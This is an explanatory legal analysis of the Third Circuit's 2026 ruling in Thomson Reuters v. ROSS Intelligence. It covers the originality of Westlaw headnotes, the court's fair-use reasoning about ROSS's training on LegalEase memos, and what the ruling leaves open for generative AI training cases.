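# Questions about generative AI training left open by the Third Circuit's ROSS ruling

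## The dispute between Thomson Reuters and ROSS, and the law it turned on

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* is a US copyright case about a start-up that trained a legal search engine on a competitor's headnotes without permission. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law, and these were written by editors at Westlaw, one of the largest legal research platforms, which Thomson Reuters owns. On September 29, 2026, the federal Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, whose territory includes Delaware, ruled that ROSS's copying was not fair use, the defence that permits some copying without permission. The case was the first federal appeal to raise squarely whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, according to Baker Botts' *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters AI Training Copyright* (2026). Copyright owners have sued OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta over the same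 question, although those companies' systems write text and ROSS's did not.

### What Westlaw sold and what ROSS built

Nobody owns US judicial opinions, and anyone may copy them. Westlaw sells a way to find the right one. Its editors write headnotes, each covering one point of law in an opinion, and file them under the Key Number System, a numbered index of legal topics. In the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that subscribers see headnotes above each opinion and can click one to reach the passage behind it. Editors keep a headnote to 800 characters where they can. They generally follow the judge's language, but each headnote has to make sense to someone who doesn't have the opinion. These two requirements conflict, which is why the parties could argue for years about whether a headnote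 is the editor's work or the judge's.

ROSS began with three University of Toronto students who entered a 2014 IBM competition with an idea for a program that would answer legal questions without the usual keyword searching. The eventual product took a question in plain English and returned passages from a collection of about ten million public judicial opinions. According to ROSS Intelligence's *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant* (2025), a keyword search first retrieved a batch of passages, and a trained model then ranked them by how well they answered the question. Users saw quotations from judges but no headnotes. ROSS advertised the product as an alternative to Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves noted that some law firms switched, and that Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus.

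### How the training worked

Training means adjusting a machine learning system by running it on many examples, which requires making copies of them. ROSS needed examples of legal questions with good and bad answers. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then paid LegalEase Solutions, a legal outsourcing firm with access to Westlaw, about $1 million for roughly 25,000 memos.

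LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, wrote memos that each consisted of one legal question followed by four to six passages from opinions. Drafters often based the question on a headnote. Their guide, excerpted in Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), instructed them to open a Westlaw topic, pick a headnote and turn its statement into a question. In the guide's example, a headnote on when Nevada courts may infer that someone has abandoned property becomes a question in nearly the same words, with "may" moved to the front. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas (2025), pointed out in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the guide also made clear that drafters should not simply paste in headnotes.

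The drafters then graded each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant, depending on whether it answered the question completely, mostly, somewhat or not at all. The great passage was most often the one that Westlaw had already linked to the headnote, so the drafters drew on the editors' work for the memos' answers as well as their questions.

For example, a memo might be based on this invented headnote: "A tenant who stays on after the lease ends, and whose rent the landlord accepts, becomes a month-to-month tenant."

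| Part of the memo | Text (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a tenant who stays on after the lease ends, and whose rent the landlord accepts, become a month-to-month tenant? |
| Great | "Where a tenant holds over and the landlord takes the rent, the law implies a tenancy from month to month." |
| Good | "By accepting the March rent, the landlord agreed to Hale's continued occupation." |
| Topical | "A lease for a fixed term ends on its stated date without notice from either side." |
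| Irrelevant | "The jury could infer from the skid marks that the driver braked late." |

ROSS next converted the memos into numerical data. By ROSS Intelligence's account, its software removed common words such as "is" and "of" and reduced the rest to dictionary form, so that "swam" and "swimming" both became "swim". It then calculated 27 numbers, or "features", describing the question, the passage and the relation between them. Each pairing of a question with a passage became a row containing these numbers and the drafter's grade, also expressed as a number, as the correct answer. The invented memo above would supply four rows. ROSS ran the rows through LambdaMART, an open-source ranking program, which learned to rank passages in the order the grades implied. ROSS's counsel told the district court that ROSS used about 80% of the memos for this training and the other 20% to check the results.

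Thomson Reuters's claim concerns the copies ROSS made while building its model. It doesn't depend on whether the finished model kept any of the memos' wording, which ROSS maintains it did not. Bibas (2023), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, traced the copies through ROSS's servers, its machine-learning portal and its employees' computers. Lawyers call this intermediate copying, meaning copying done to make a product whose users never see the copied material.

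A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, differs at almost every one of these steps. Developers first train it on enormous quantities of ordinary text, such as books and web pages, and for most of that training nobody grades its answers. The model learns grammar, facts and style by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. When asked a question, it composes new text, which may or may not resemble something it was trained on. This makes it generative AI, the term for systems that produce new text, images, sound or code. ROSS's model learned only which existing passage to put first, so it was non-generative AI, which sorts or retrieves what already exists. The models also differ in breadth. JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use* contrasts general-purpose models with one that ROSS trained on legal research content to produce more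 of the same. The two kinds of AI are harder to separate by their engineering. ROSS's lawyers told the appeals court that the company's search engine rested on the same fundamental technology as any AI model, and they described its use of neural language models, although LambdaMART itself ranks by adding up the results of many small decision trees.

### From 2,830 headnotes to 2,243

Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of copying 21,787 headnotes. The courts have so far ruled on about a tenth of them because of a concession by ROSS's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross. She paired each memo question with the most similar headnote, and each headnote with the most similar passage in the opinion, then scored how close each pair was from one to five. In 3,384 cases, the question closely matched the headnote, but the headnote was not a near-verbatim quotation from the judge. The parties disagreed about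 whether valid copyrights still covered 554 of these. Thomson Reuters asked for a ruling without a trial on the other 2,830.

Bibas then compared questions, headnotes and opinions one by one. He kept only the 2,243 headnotes where the question tracked the headnote so closely, and the opinion so loosely, that any reasonable jury would have to find copying. He left the others for trial, along with any dispute about whether particular copyrights had expired.

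The differences between a headnote and the opinion it summarized could be slight. The real headnotes are under seal, so Bibas invented an example based on a Supreme Court opinion on originality. In his example, both the headnote and ROSS's question say that a work "has some minimal degree of creativity", where the Supreme Court wrote that it "possesses at least some minimal degree of creativity". ROSS's counsel often said that the company had used just 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That figure matches the 21,787 headnotes Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of copying, while the 2,243 headnotes make up about 0.008%.

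### The legal ideas

Copyright protects only original works, but to qualify, a work need only be created independently and with a small amount of creativity. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that an alphabetical list of a town's telephone subscribers does not meet this standard, though an editor's list of fifty favourite restaurants would. The standard is harder to apply to headnotes because an editor makes the selection but many of the words come from a judge.

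If the copied material is original, the copier can still claim fair use but bears the burden of proving it. A court weighs four factors. Suppose a critic quotes six lines of a new novel in a newspaper review. The first factor, the purpose of the use, favors the critic because the lines are quoted for criticism. The second, the nature of the copied work, favors the novelist because fiction is close to the core of what copyright protects. The third, the amount taken, favors the critic because six lines are a small part of a novel. The fourth, the effect on the market for the work, also favors the critic because people don't buy the newspaper instead of the novel. The critic wins because courts give the first and fourth factors the most weight rather than counting all four equally.

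The first factor depends largely on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or different character from the original's. A parody that borrows a song's opening line to mock the song is transformative. The Supreme Court tightened the test in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over a magazine's use of a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince instead of the photograph it was based on. Under that decision, if the original and the copy serve the same or a highly similar purpose and the copier's use is commercial, the first factor will probably count against the copier unless the copier has another justification.

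Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, which a judge may grant when there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters to the result. For example, if a driver admits running a red light and a camera confirms it, the judge can decide who was at fault and leave only the damages to a jury.

The last two terms are holding and dictum. A holding is the part of a ruling that was needed to decide the case, and it binds later courts that answer to the court that made it. A dictum is an unnecessary remark that binds no court. Suppose a court rules that a ban on vehicles in a park covers a motorcycle, and adds that a child's scooter would be fine. The ruling on the motorcycle is the holding and the remark about the scooter is a dictum, so a judge in a later scooter case is free to disagree with it.

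### From the 2020 suit to the 2026 argument

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in the federal district court in Delaware on May 6, 2020. That December, the founders posted the company's *Announcement* (2020), telling customers that the platform would close on January 31, 2021. ROSS blames the lawsuit for the closure, but Thomson Reuters disputes that. The litigation continued for five years after the platform closed.

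Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge, heard the case. In September 2023 he left most of it for a jury. He thought then that the headnotes' originality depended on how much they overlapped with the judicial opinions, and that fair use depended on what ROSS's system did with the headnotes. If the system had only studied language patterns to find quotations from judges, he considered the copying transformative, like the copying in two earlier cases where companies copied video-game software to learn how to work with it. The comparison with those cases would fail if ROSS had used the headnotes to replicate the editors' drafting.

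Bibas postponed the August 2024 trial two days before it was due to start and invited new briefs. On February 11, 2025, he reversed himself on both originality and fair use. He now reasoned that an editor who picks the important words out of an opinion is like a sculptor choosing what to cut from a block of marble, and that the result is original even when the words are the judge's. On fair use, he set aside the video-game cases because they concerned computer code and the copying in them had been necessary to reach ideas that copyright does not protect. ROSS, by contrast, could have written its own questions or paid LegalEase to write them from scratch. Thomson Reuters won the first factor because ROSS had copied to build a competing research tool, and the fourth because of the harm to Westlaw's market and to a potential market for AI training data. ROSS won the second and third because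 headnotes are not very creative and the public never saw them in its product. Bibas found that the first and fourth factors outweighed the others, but cautioned that the case before him involved only non-generative AI.

The judge had read the same precedents twice and reached opposite results, so he had good reason to want a higher court's view. On April 4, 2025, he put the remaining trial on hold and allowed an immediate appeal, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Allows Early Appeal of Westlaw AI Fair-Use Decision* (2025). In a District of Delaware (2025) opinion that May, he stood by his second ruling but conceded that the questions "are hard under existing precedent". The Third Circuit took the case in June 2025.

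Three Third Circuit judges, L. Felipe Restrepo, Montgomery-Reeves and Emil Bove, heard argument on June 11, 2026. Bove repeatedly asked ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, how using ROSS would have differed from logging into Westlaw. In the court's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026), Davies concedes that for a user trying to find a case, "at some level, they're the same". He said the difference lay in how ROSS worked internally and in the fact that its answers were all quotations from opinions. Dale Cendali, for Thomson Reuters, used the quotations against him, arguing that a tool that returns cases and quotes does what Westlaw does and is nothing like generative AI that writes a brief. Thomson Reuters had not asked for a broad ruling. Its written brief told the judges that they need not decide whether all AI training on copyrighted material is fair use, and that in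 some circumstances it might be.

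## What the court decided and what it left open

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Judge Bibas's second ruling. The court held that the 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. It filed its opinion under seal and released it the next day, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a commentary on the decision (Brinsa, 2026).

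The appeal came in the middle of the case, which narrowed what the judges had to decide. Federal law normally makes a losing party wait for a final judgment before appealing, but a trial judge can certify legal questions for an early answer. Bibas certified two: whether the headnotes and the Key Number System were original as a matter of law, and whether ROSS's use of the headnotes was fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that a court hearing this kind of appeal generally keeps to the certified questions, though it may consider any ground for reversing. Neither question covered Thomson Reuters's separate claim that ROSS interfered with its contracts, or the amount ROSS should pay.

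Both answers came on summary judgment. They settle both questions on the evidence in ROSS's case, but another defendant with different evidence could still get a trial under the same legal test.

### Why the court called it an ordinary case

ROSS had presented its appeal as a test of the whole AI industry. Its opening brief called its use of the headnotes "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). In March 2026, ROSS sent the judges a letter about two filings that Anthropic had made against the Defense Department. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reported ROSS's argument that a finding of fair use was "paramount" to national security because the government relies heavily on AI models, which need training data. ROSS's lawyer began the June argument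 by warning that Bibas's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit's transcript (2026).

On the second page of the opinion, Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's framing makes the case appear to concern the future of legal AI, but "this is no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges had to decide whether the headnotes were original and whether ROSS's use of them was fair. She added that copyright disputes often involve new technology, and that the Third Circuit regularly applies established principles to it. She cited the court's 1986 decision about software for running a dental laboratory.

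In context, "ordinary" describes the court's method. ROSS wanted the importance of AI to weigh in its favor, and the court declined to create a separate test for AI training. Both sides in a generative AI case could read too much into the phrase. The company could stress that the court saw a routine fight between two competitors, and the plaintiff could reply that if ordinary rules governed ROSS, they govern everyone. The passage supports both points but doesn't settle either. World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no ‘ordinary copyright case’* (2026) rejected the label but accepted that the case is distinct from the generative AI ones. As a description of the dispute, the phrase doesn't bind later courts.

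### Originality

ROSS first argued that the headnotes were too close to the judges' words for anyone to own the copyright. The court disagreed because writing them required editorial choices. As quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves wrote that each headnote had to include enough facts and reasoning to stand alone while accurately reflecting the passage it summarized. Editors also decided which legal issue each headnote would cover. "Because these decisions show the requisite minimal 'creative spark,' the headnotes are original," she concluded.

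For the invented tenancy opinion in the sample memo, one editor might write a headnote about the landlord accepting rent, while another might leave out the rent and emphasize that the tenant stayed past the end of the lease. Both headnotes could be accurate, and the editor is free to choose between them. Under the court's reasoning, that freedom makes the headnote copyrightable, even if the sentence is dull.

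The standard counter-argument is the merger doctrine. When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect the wording, because owning the wording would amount to owning the idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got this doctrine wrong. The objection is somewhat persuasive where the idea is a rule of law that a headnote must state correctly in a sentence or two.

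### The purpose of the use

The court gave a little weight to ROSS's best fact on the first factor, which was that its customers never saw a headnote. Montgomery-Reeves described training as an intermediate step that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use".

She then looked at what the training was for. Westlaw provides headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and ROSS trained on them so that its own platform could do the same. Because the two shared an ultimate purpose, the court called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best".

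The result depends on the court describing the purpose of ROSS's use by the finished product. If the court had looked only at the training step, it might have described the purpose as teaching a program which passages answer which questions, which sounds much less like what a lawyer does with a headnote. But that description would have helped ROSS less than it seems to, because Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on the same headnotes.

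Under the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision, a commercial copier whose purpose is highly similar to the original's needs some other justification. ROSS cited the software cases, where copying had been necessary. According to Brinsa, the court answered that ROSS had ten million free judicial opinions from which to write its training questions and used headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The record hurt ROSS on this point because it included a description of the headnotes as "an easy way" to frame questions. The court also distinguished Google's scanning of library books, which produced a search tool that could direct readers to the books.

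The point about ease is convincing on these facts because LegalEase's drafters were already working with the opinions and could have based their questions on them. But the argument depends on the opinions being free to use. A developer who could show that no public-domain text would do the same job could argue that copying was necessary. The court would then have to address a claim that ROSS could not make.

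### The footnote on good faith

In a footnote, the court also described how people connected with ROSS tried to get access to Westlaw. ROSS sought to use the credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this would violate Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a solo practitioner. Another used a student account without disclosing that they worked for a rival. The court added that good faith, if it still has any bearing on fair use, weighed against ROSS.

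The hedge in that sentence reflects unsettled law on whether bad faith matters to fair use. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court counted a magazine's knowing use of a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs against it. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Court said that scepticism about whether bad faith has any role in fair use was justified, but it did not rule out such a role. The Third Circuit did not decide whether bad faith matters. It said which side the conduct would favour if it did, and the result does not appear to depend on that conduct.

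The conduct in the footnote also differs from continuing after Thomson Reuters refused a licence. The Supreme Court said in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody, that being refused permission does not count against an otherwise fair use. Someone who believes a use is fair may still ask for a licence to avoid a lawsuit, but posing as a solo practitioner is harder to explain as an effort to avoid one.

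So copyright owners can cite the footnote when a developer has obtained its material by deception, but it gives them little support. A court could accept all of it and still hold that good faith is irrelevant to the analysis.

### The nature of the headnotes and the amount taken

The second factor, the nature of the copied work, slightly favored ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual. Authors have a stronger claim to control work they haven't yet released, and copyright leaves facts free for everyone to use. The court could find the headnotes original and still count their factual character in ROSS's favor, because a work can be original enough for copyright while being much less creative than a novel. Bibas had reached the same result in 2025 and noted that this factor seldom decides a case, according to the law firm FKKS (2025).

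On the third factor, the amount taken, the appeals court departed from Bibas. ROSS argued that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes, a figure that counts every headnote Thomson Reuters accused it of copying. The ruling covered a much smaller share, but even that wouldn't have helped ROSS, because the court rejected its way of measuring. ROSS measured its copying against Westlaw's whole collection, while the court treated each headnote as a complete work. On that view, someone who copies one poem from a website of a thousand poems has taken a whole work and cannot defend the copying as a tenth of a percent of the site.

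The court then found that ROSS had taken more than it needed, because the opinions were freely available and ROSS had no transformative purpose to justify the copying.

Bibas had instead looked at how much of the copied material ROSS made available to the public, and found that the third factor favored ROSS because its product displayed no headnotes. Under his approach, copies that stay inside a training process don't count against the developer on that factor, even if there are millions of them. The Third Circuit does count them, and the developer has to show that its purpose required them. This is the clearest way in which the appeal left ROSS worse off, and it matters to developers who copy whole works but try to keep them out of their products' answers.

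The binding force of the appeals court's finding on the third factor is open to argument. Bibas found that the factor favored ROSS and still reached the same overall result, so a later defendant could argue that the appeals court's finding was unnecessary and therefore dictum. That argument would be difficult to win, since the court weighed the factor in deciding the case. The defendant might do better to argue that the finding partly depended on the first factor. If a use is transformative, its purpose may require copying much more.

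### The effect on the market

The fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The evidence for this was unusually direct. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS advertised prices "in line with" Westlaw's, that its executives hoped customers would treat its product as a substitute, and that some law firms switched.

ROSS closed in January 2021, so its actual effect on Westlaw's sales was probably small. A small effect doesn't excuse a defendant, because courts also consider what would happen if similar copying became widespread. Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, but ROSS's competition with Westlaw did not depend on anyone buying or selling such data.

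The finding leaves a gap that later cases will have to address. The substitute was ROSS's platform, which did not give subscribers the headnotes. A law firm that switched was replacing Westlaw's whole service, including its search tools and collection of opinions, and might have done so because ROSS's search was better or its interface simpler. The gap was easy to overlook because ROSS's executives had set out to replace the product that the headnotes were written for. When a copier's product does a different job from the original, a court will need to explain more carefully how the copying itself caused the lost sales.

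Three factors favored Thomson Reuters and one slightly favored ROSS, but the three all depended on the purpose ROSS shared with Thomson Reuters. That shared purpose decided the first factor, left ROSS without a reason to copy whole headnotes under the third, and meant its product could replace Westlaw under the fourth. If a defendant persuades a court that its training had a different purpose, all three would need to be argued again.

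### The reply on public benefit

ROSS also argued, unsuccessfully, that its copying served the public. It said the copying would widen access to the law and that a ruling against it would hold back the development of AI. This is a legitimate argument in a fair use case because the Supreme Court, in *Google v. Oracle*, told judges to take account of the public benefits that copying is likely to produce.

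Montgomery-Reeves began responding to the claim about AI development in the opinion's opening passage, where she noted ROSS's accusation that Thomson Reuters was trying to squelch innovative technology. She answered that the court regularly applies existing copyright principles to new technologies. On that approach, an innovative copier must still show that its use is fair.

The court's other findings weaken the claim about access to the law. Judicial opinions were already free. ROSS's search engine may well have helped people find the right one, but the benefit that matters is that of copying the headnotes, and ROSS could have trained on questions written from the opinions themselves. Bibas had made a similar point in 2025, writing that "[t]he public has no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law," as quoted by FKKS. He added that copyright encourages people to build things that help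 society, such as good research tools, by letting them earn money from the work.

ROSS's position has some merit, because memos written from scratch would have cost more and taken longer, and a start-up that couldn't afford them would have had nothing to offer the public. But the court's view that ease does not justify copying rules out this argument for ROSS. A developer whose product could not exist without the copying could make a stronger claim of public benefit. Whether that claim succeeded would depend on what the product did and whom it harmed.

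### What the court said about generative AI

Describing ROSS's product for the court, Montgomery-Reeves wrote that "ROSS's AI was not a generative AI," explaining that it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case.

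That sentence describes one search engine. In it, the court does not say whether training a generative system is fair use, or that it would treat such systems differently. The wider questions remain open because a court decides the case before it, and this case did not involve a generative model. Even if the court had predicted how a company like OpenAI would fare, the prediction would have been dictum.

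It is harder to tell whether the sentence limits the holding. Only some of a case's facts determine how far its holding reaches. If a court holds a van driver liable for speeding past a school, the van's colour doesn't limit the holding, but whether it was an ambulance on a call might well matter. A later court therefore has to decide whether ROSS's inability to write new text is a fact that limits the holding.

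The opinion gives some support to each answer. In explaining why ROSS's purpose was too close to Westlaw's, the court pointed to a competing legal research platform, and a generative system could be one too. A chatbot trained on headnotes and sold to lawyers as a replacement for Westlaw would be hard to distinguish from ROSS solely on the ground that it writes its own sentences. But ROSS's product resembled Westlaw partly because it only returned passages from opinions. A general-purpose model that also drafts letters and debugs code does not have such an obvious counterpart among the works it was trained on. The sentence is best read as marking a difference that a later defendant may rely on if the defendant can explain why it changes the analysis of purpose or harm.

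The opinion's definition of AI could become part of that argument. In a footnote, the court said it was using the term for machine learning in which a program analyses data to learn a task from examples of inputs paired with outputs. This closely fits ROSS's graded memos. A model that learns to predict the next fragment of text also learns from pairs, with the earlier text as the input and the next fragment as the output, although nobody has to write the answers. This weakens an argument that a language model developer's lawyer might make, that ordinary web pages and books contain no such pairs.

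Bibas was more explicit in February 2025, when he said that the AI landscape was changing rapidly and noted "for readers" that "only non-generative AI is before me today". FKKS took this to leave developers of large language models ample room to distinguish their cases on the facts. Bibas was warning people who might overread his ruling, while the quoted sentence from Montgomery-Reeves describes how ROSS's product worked. The legal effect is much the same, since neither judge ruled on generative AI or said that the reasoning about ROSS was limited to non-generative systems.

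### Other questions without an answer

The court expressly left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words verbatim can be original. Brinsa noted that the court had no need to decide this because none of the 2,243 headnotes before it was verbatim. ROSS's expert and then Bibas had already screened the headnotes, partly by how far they departed from the opinions, and only those that passed reached the appeals court.

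Bibas (2025) had gone further, comparing the editor to a sculptor and reasoning that choosing a sentence from a long opinion can be original even if the editor changes nothing. In the invented memo, the "great" passage says that the law implies a month-to-month tenancy when a tenant holds over and the landlord takes the rent. If a Westlaw editor had used that sentence verbatim as the headnote, the editor would have contributed only the choice of sentence, and Bibas would call that enough. The Third Circuit has neither adopted nor rejected his view. The question could come up again in this case, because about nine-tenths of the headnotes that Thomson Reuters accuses ROSS of copying still await a ruling.

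The appeals court also left open whether the Key Number System is original. Bibas had found that it was and included the issue in the questions he certified for appeal. The appeals court treated the issue as forfeited because ROSS never challenged the system's originality in its briefs. Bibas's finding therefore stands in the dispute between these two companies, but no appeals court has endorsed it. Another company that copied a publisher's subject index could still argue that the index is too mechanical for copyright.

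On appeal, ROSS also did not dispute that LegalEase and Morae Global had copied headnotes, or that their actions were attributable to ROSS, so the court accepted both points without examining them. The ruling therefore sets no test for when a contractor's copying becomes the customer's responsibility, which could matter to developers who buy training material from contractors.

| Status | Matter | Basis |
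|---|---|---|
| Held | The 2,243 headnotes are original | Editors chose what to cover, what to include and how to word it |
| Held | ROSS's use of them was not fair | ROSS copied for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw |
| Assumed | LegalEase and Morae Global copied headnotes | ROSS did not contest this on appeal |
| Assumed | Their actions count as ROSS's | ROSS did not contest this on appeal |
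| Reserved | Whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words verbatim is original | None of the 2,243 did so |
| Reserved | Whether the Key Number System is original | ROSS forfeited the issue by leaving it out of its briefs |
| Reserved | Whether training generative AI is fair use | ROSS's system was not generative |

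## The case for keeping the ruling away from generative AI

A company that trains generative models can respond to the ROSS ruling in two ways. It can accept the ruling but argue that it applies only to ROSS's facts, or it can argue that the Third Circuit decided the case wrongly and that other courts should not follow it. A judge can accept the first argument by finding only that a chatbot differs from ROSS's search engine in ways that matter, but accepting the second means disagreeing with a federal appeals court, which trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania are not free to do.

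### Confining the ruling to ROSS's facts

A week after the decision, Markus Brinsa, a commentator on AI governance, wrote, "Anyone reading it as a ruling on ChatGPT is reading something that isn't there." Brinsa's reasons were that ROSS's system generated no text and that ROSS had designed it to replace the product whose editors wrote the copied material. Before the court released its reasoning, a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) had also distinguished the case from the dozens of other suits over AI training. Thomson Reuters had left room for the distinction in its position on appeal, which Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* summarized as "no fair use here, maybe elsewhere".

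Commentators had expected something like this since Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, described ROSS's technology as "a decidedly niche application" in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). But the law firm Klehr Harrison, in *In a First of Its Kind Ruling a Delaware Federal Court Rejects*, considered the ruling's recognition of a market for training licences very useful to plaintiffs in the generative AI cases.

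Competition is the strongest support for the narrow reading. ROSS priced and advertised its service against one named product. The developer of a general chatbot trained on a gardening manual, by contrast, didn't set out to replace the manual and may not know it is in the training data. The chatbot's customers want help with spreadsheets and difficult emails as well as gardening. Some of them may stop buying gardening books, but the manual's author will find no advertisement comparing the two products and no executive who hoped readers would switch.

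ROSS also had an unusually good alternative to copying the headnotes, because free judicial opinions contained the same law. The training data of a general-purpose model has no comparable substitute. In 2026, US copyright has expired on books published before 1931, but a model trained only on those books would contain no information about transistors or the structure of DNA. Developers can add government publications and openly licensed text such as Wikipedia. Evidence is needed to establish how much worse the resulting model would be, and ROSS's case produced none because ROSS never needed text of that breadth.

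A chatbot writes new text, and ROSS's engine didn't. People tend to mention this difference first, but it is a less dependable reason to keep the ruling away from generative AI. Technology companies say that generative systems transform the works they learn from into something new, while copyright owners reply that the new material competes with theirs, as Claims Journal reported. ROSS could avoid that reply because its users saw only public judicial opinions. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit whose members want their writing to reach a wide public, supported ROSS and told the Third Circuit that such outputs "cannot substitute for Westlaw's proprietary content". A chatbot's developer can't promise as much about what the chatbot writes. Writing new text may help a developer show that its use has a different character, but it also widens the range of works that the product might displace.

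These differences limit what the Third Circuit decided, but they don't show that its reasoning applies only to companies like ROSS. Brinsa saw this, and followed the remark about ChatGPT with a warning that "methods travel further than holdings". The court considered what the finished product was for, whether ROSS needed the headnotes, and whether the product could replace Westlaw, and a judge can ask the same questions about a generative model.

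Suppose a medical publisher employs pharmacists to write short summaries of drug interactions from public government labels. A start-up trains a chatbot on the summaries without permission and sells it to hospitals as a cheaper version of the publisher's service. The chatbot composes its own sentences, so the start-up's lawyers can truthfully say that it differs from what ROSS built. But the start-up sells the same help to the same buyers, and it could have used the labels instead. The Third Circuit has not said that composing sentences matters in itself, so the lawyers would have to persuade the judge that it does, even when the product does the same job as the original.

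The narrow reading therefore protects some uses of generative AI much better than others. It gives the developer of a general chatbot a good defense against the gardening author, but a poor one against a publisher if the developer advertises the chatbot as a replacement for the publisher's service. A developer could face both claims over the same model. Law360 reported that copyright lawyers expected pending AI cases to test how far the court's reasoning extends almost immediately.

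### The argument that ROSS should have won

Critics of the ruling want more than a limit on it. Many argued during the appeal that ROSS's copying was fair. They did so in amicus briefs, which people outside a case file to advise the judges. The docket in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists ten such briefs for ROSS. Technology trade groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice, filed one together. *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs* (Tushnet, 2025) describes another, in which the copyright professors Rebecca Tushnet, Edward Lee, Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman argued that training is fair use. In November 2026, ROSS asked all the Third Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants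 Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

Some of ROSS's supporters were optimistic before the June argument because the Third Circuit had recently ruled on fair use in a dispute between ASTM, a standards organization, and UpCodes, a website that posts building standards that governments have made part of the law. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026), whose author had joined a brief for ROSS, said that ROSS "could not have asked for a better fair use precedent". Both sides in the ROSS appeal filed extra briefs about the UpCodes decision in May. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because the public needs the exact text of standards that builders are legally required to follow, but nobody is required to follow a headnote.

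Authors Alliance argued that Bibas had confused competing users with competing uses. The group agreed that ROSS and Thomson Reuters competed, but said the claim concerned copyright in headnotes, not in Westlaw as a whole. It told the judges that copyright protects "original expression, not markets or business models". A lawyer on Westlaw reads a headnote to understand a point of law and to find other cases about it. ROSS drew statistical relationships from the memos to teach software which passages were relevant, and its customers couldn't read the headnotes.

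The group supported this with examples of uses that Bibas's approach would endanger, some more convincing than others. One was 2 Live Crew's rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the subject of *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*. Authors Alliance said the parody would look suspect because the parodist and the songwriter both work in the music business. Whether or not that follows from Bibas's reasoning, it doesn't follow from the Third Circuit's. 2 Live Crew copied the song to make fun of it, a purpose the original never had, regardless of who bought the records.

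*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) is harder to dismiss because the copying led to a product that competed with Sony's console. Connectix copied Sony's PlayStation software while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The Ninth Circuit called the program "modestly transformative" and found the copying fair. The Third Circuit distinguished the software cases because the copying in them was necessary. If necessity is what separates Connectix from ROSS, making a rival product doesn't by itself defeat the fair use defense of a developer who can prove that it needed the copies.

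Authors Alliance also mentioned artists who sketch famous paintings to study them. This example may be the most awkward for the court, because a painter's practice sketches lead to paintings that could hang in the same galleries as the originals, and a judge who looked only at those later paintings might say that the purposes match. Owners of paintings don't sue over sketchbooks, so courts have had little occasion to explain why the practice is fair. Developers often compare training with this kind of learning. The comparison has its own problems, but the Third Circuit did not need to address them in a case about a search engine that ROSS sold as an alternative to Westlaw.

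The court judged training by the finished product, an approach that another supporter of ROSS, Abraham Kang, had already criticized. In *Amicus Brief of Abraham Kang in Supp of ROSS*, Kang (2025) imagined splitting ROSS into two companies. One would convert headnotes into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and the other would license the embeddings to build a search tool. Kang argued that the same technology would then be lawful, so legality would depend on how the founders had structured their business.

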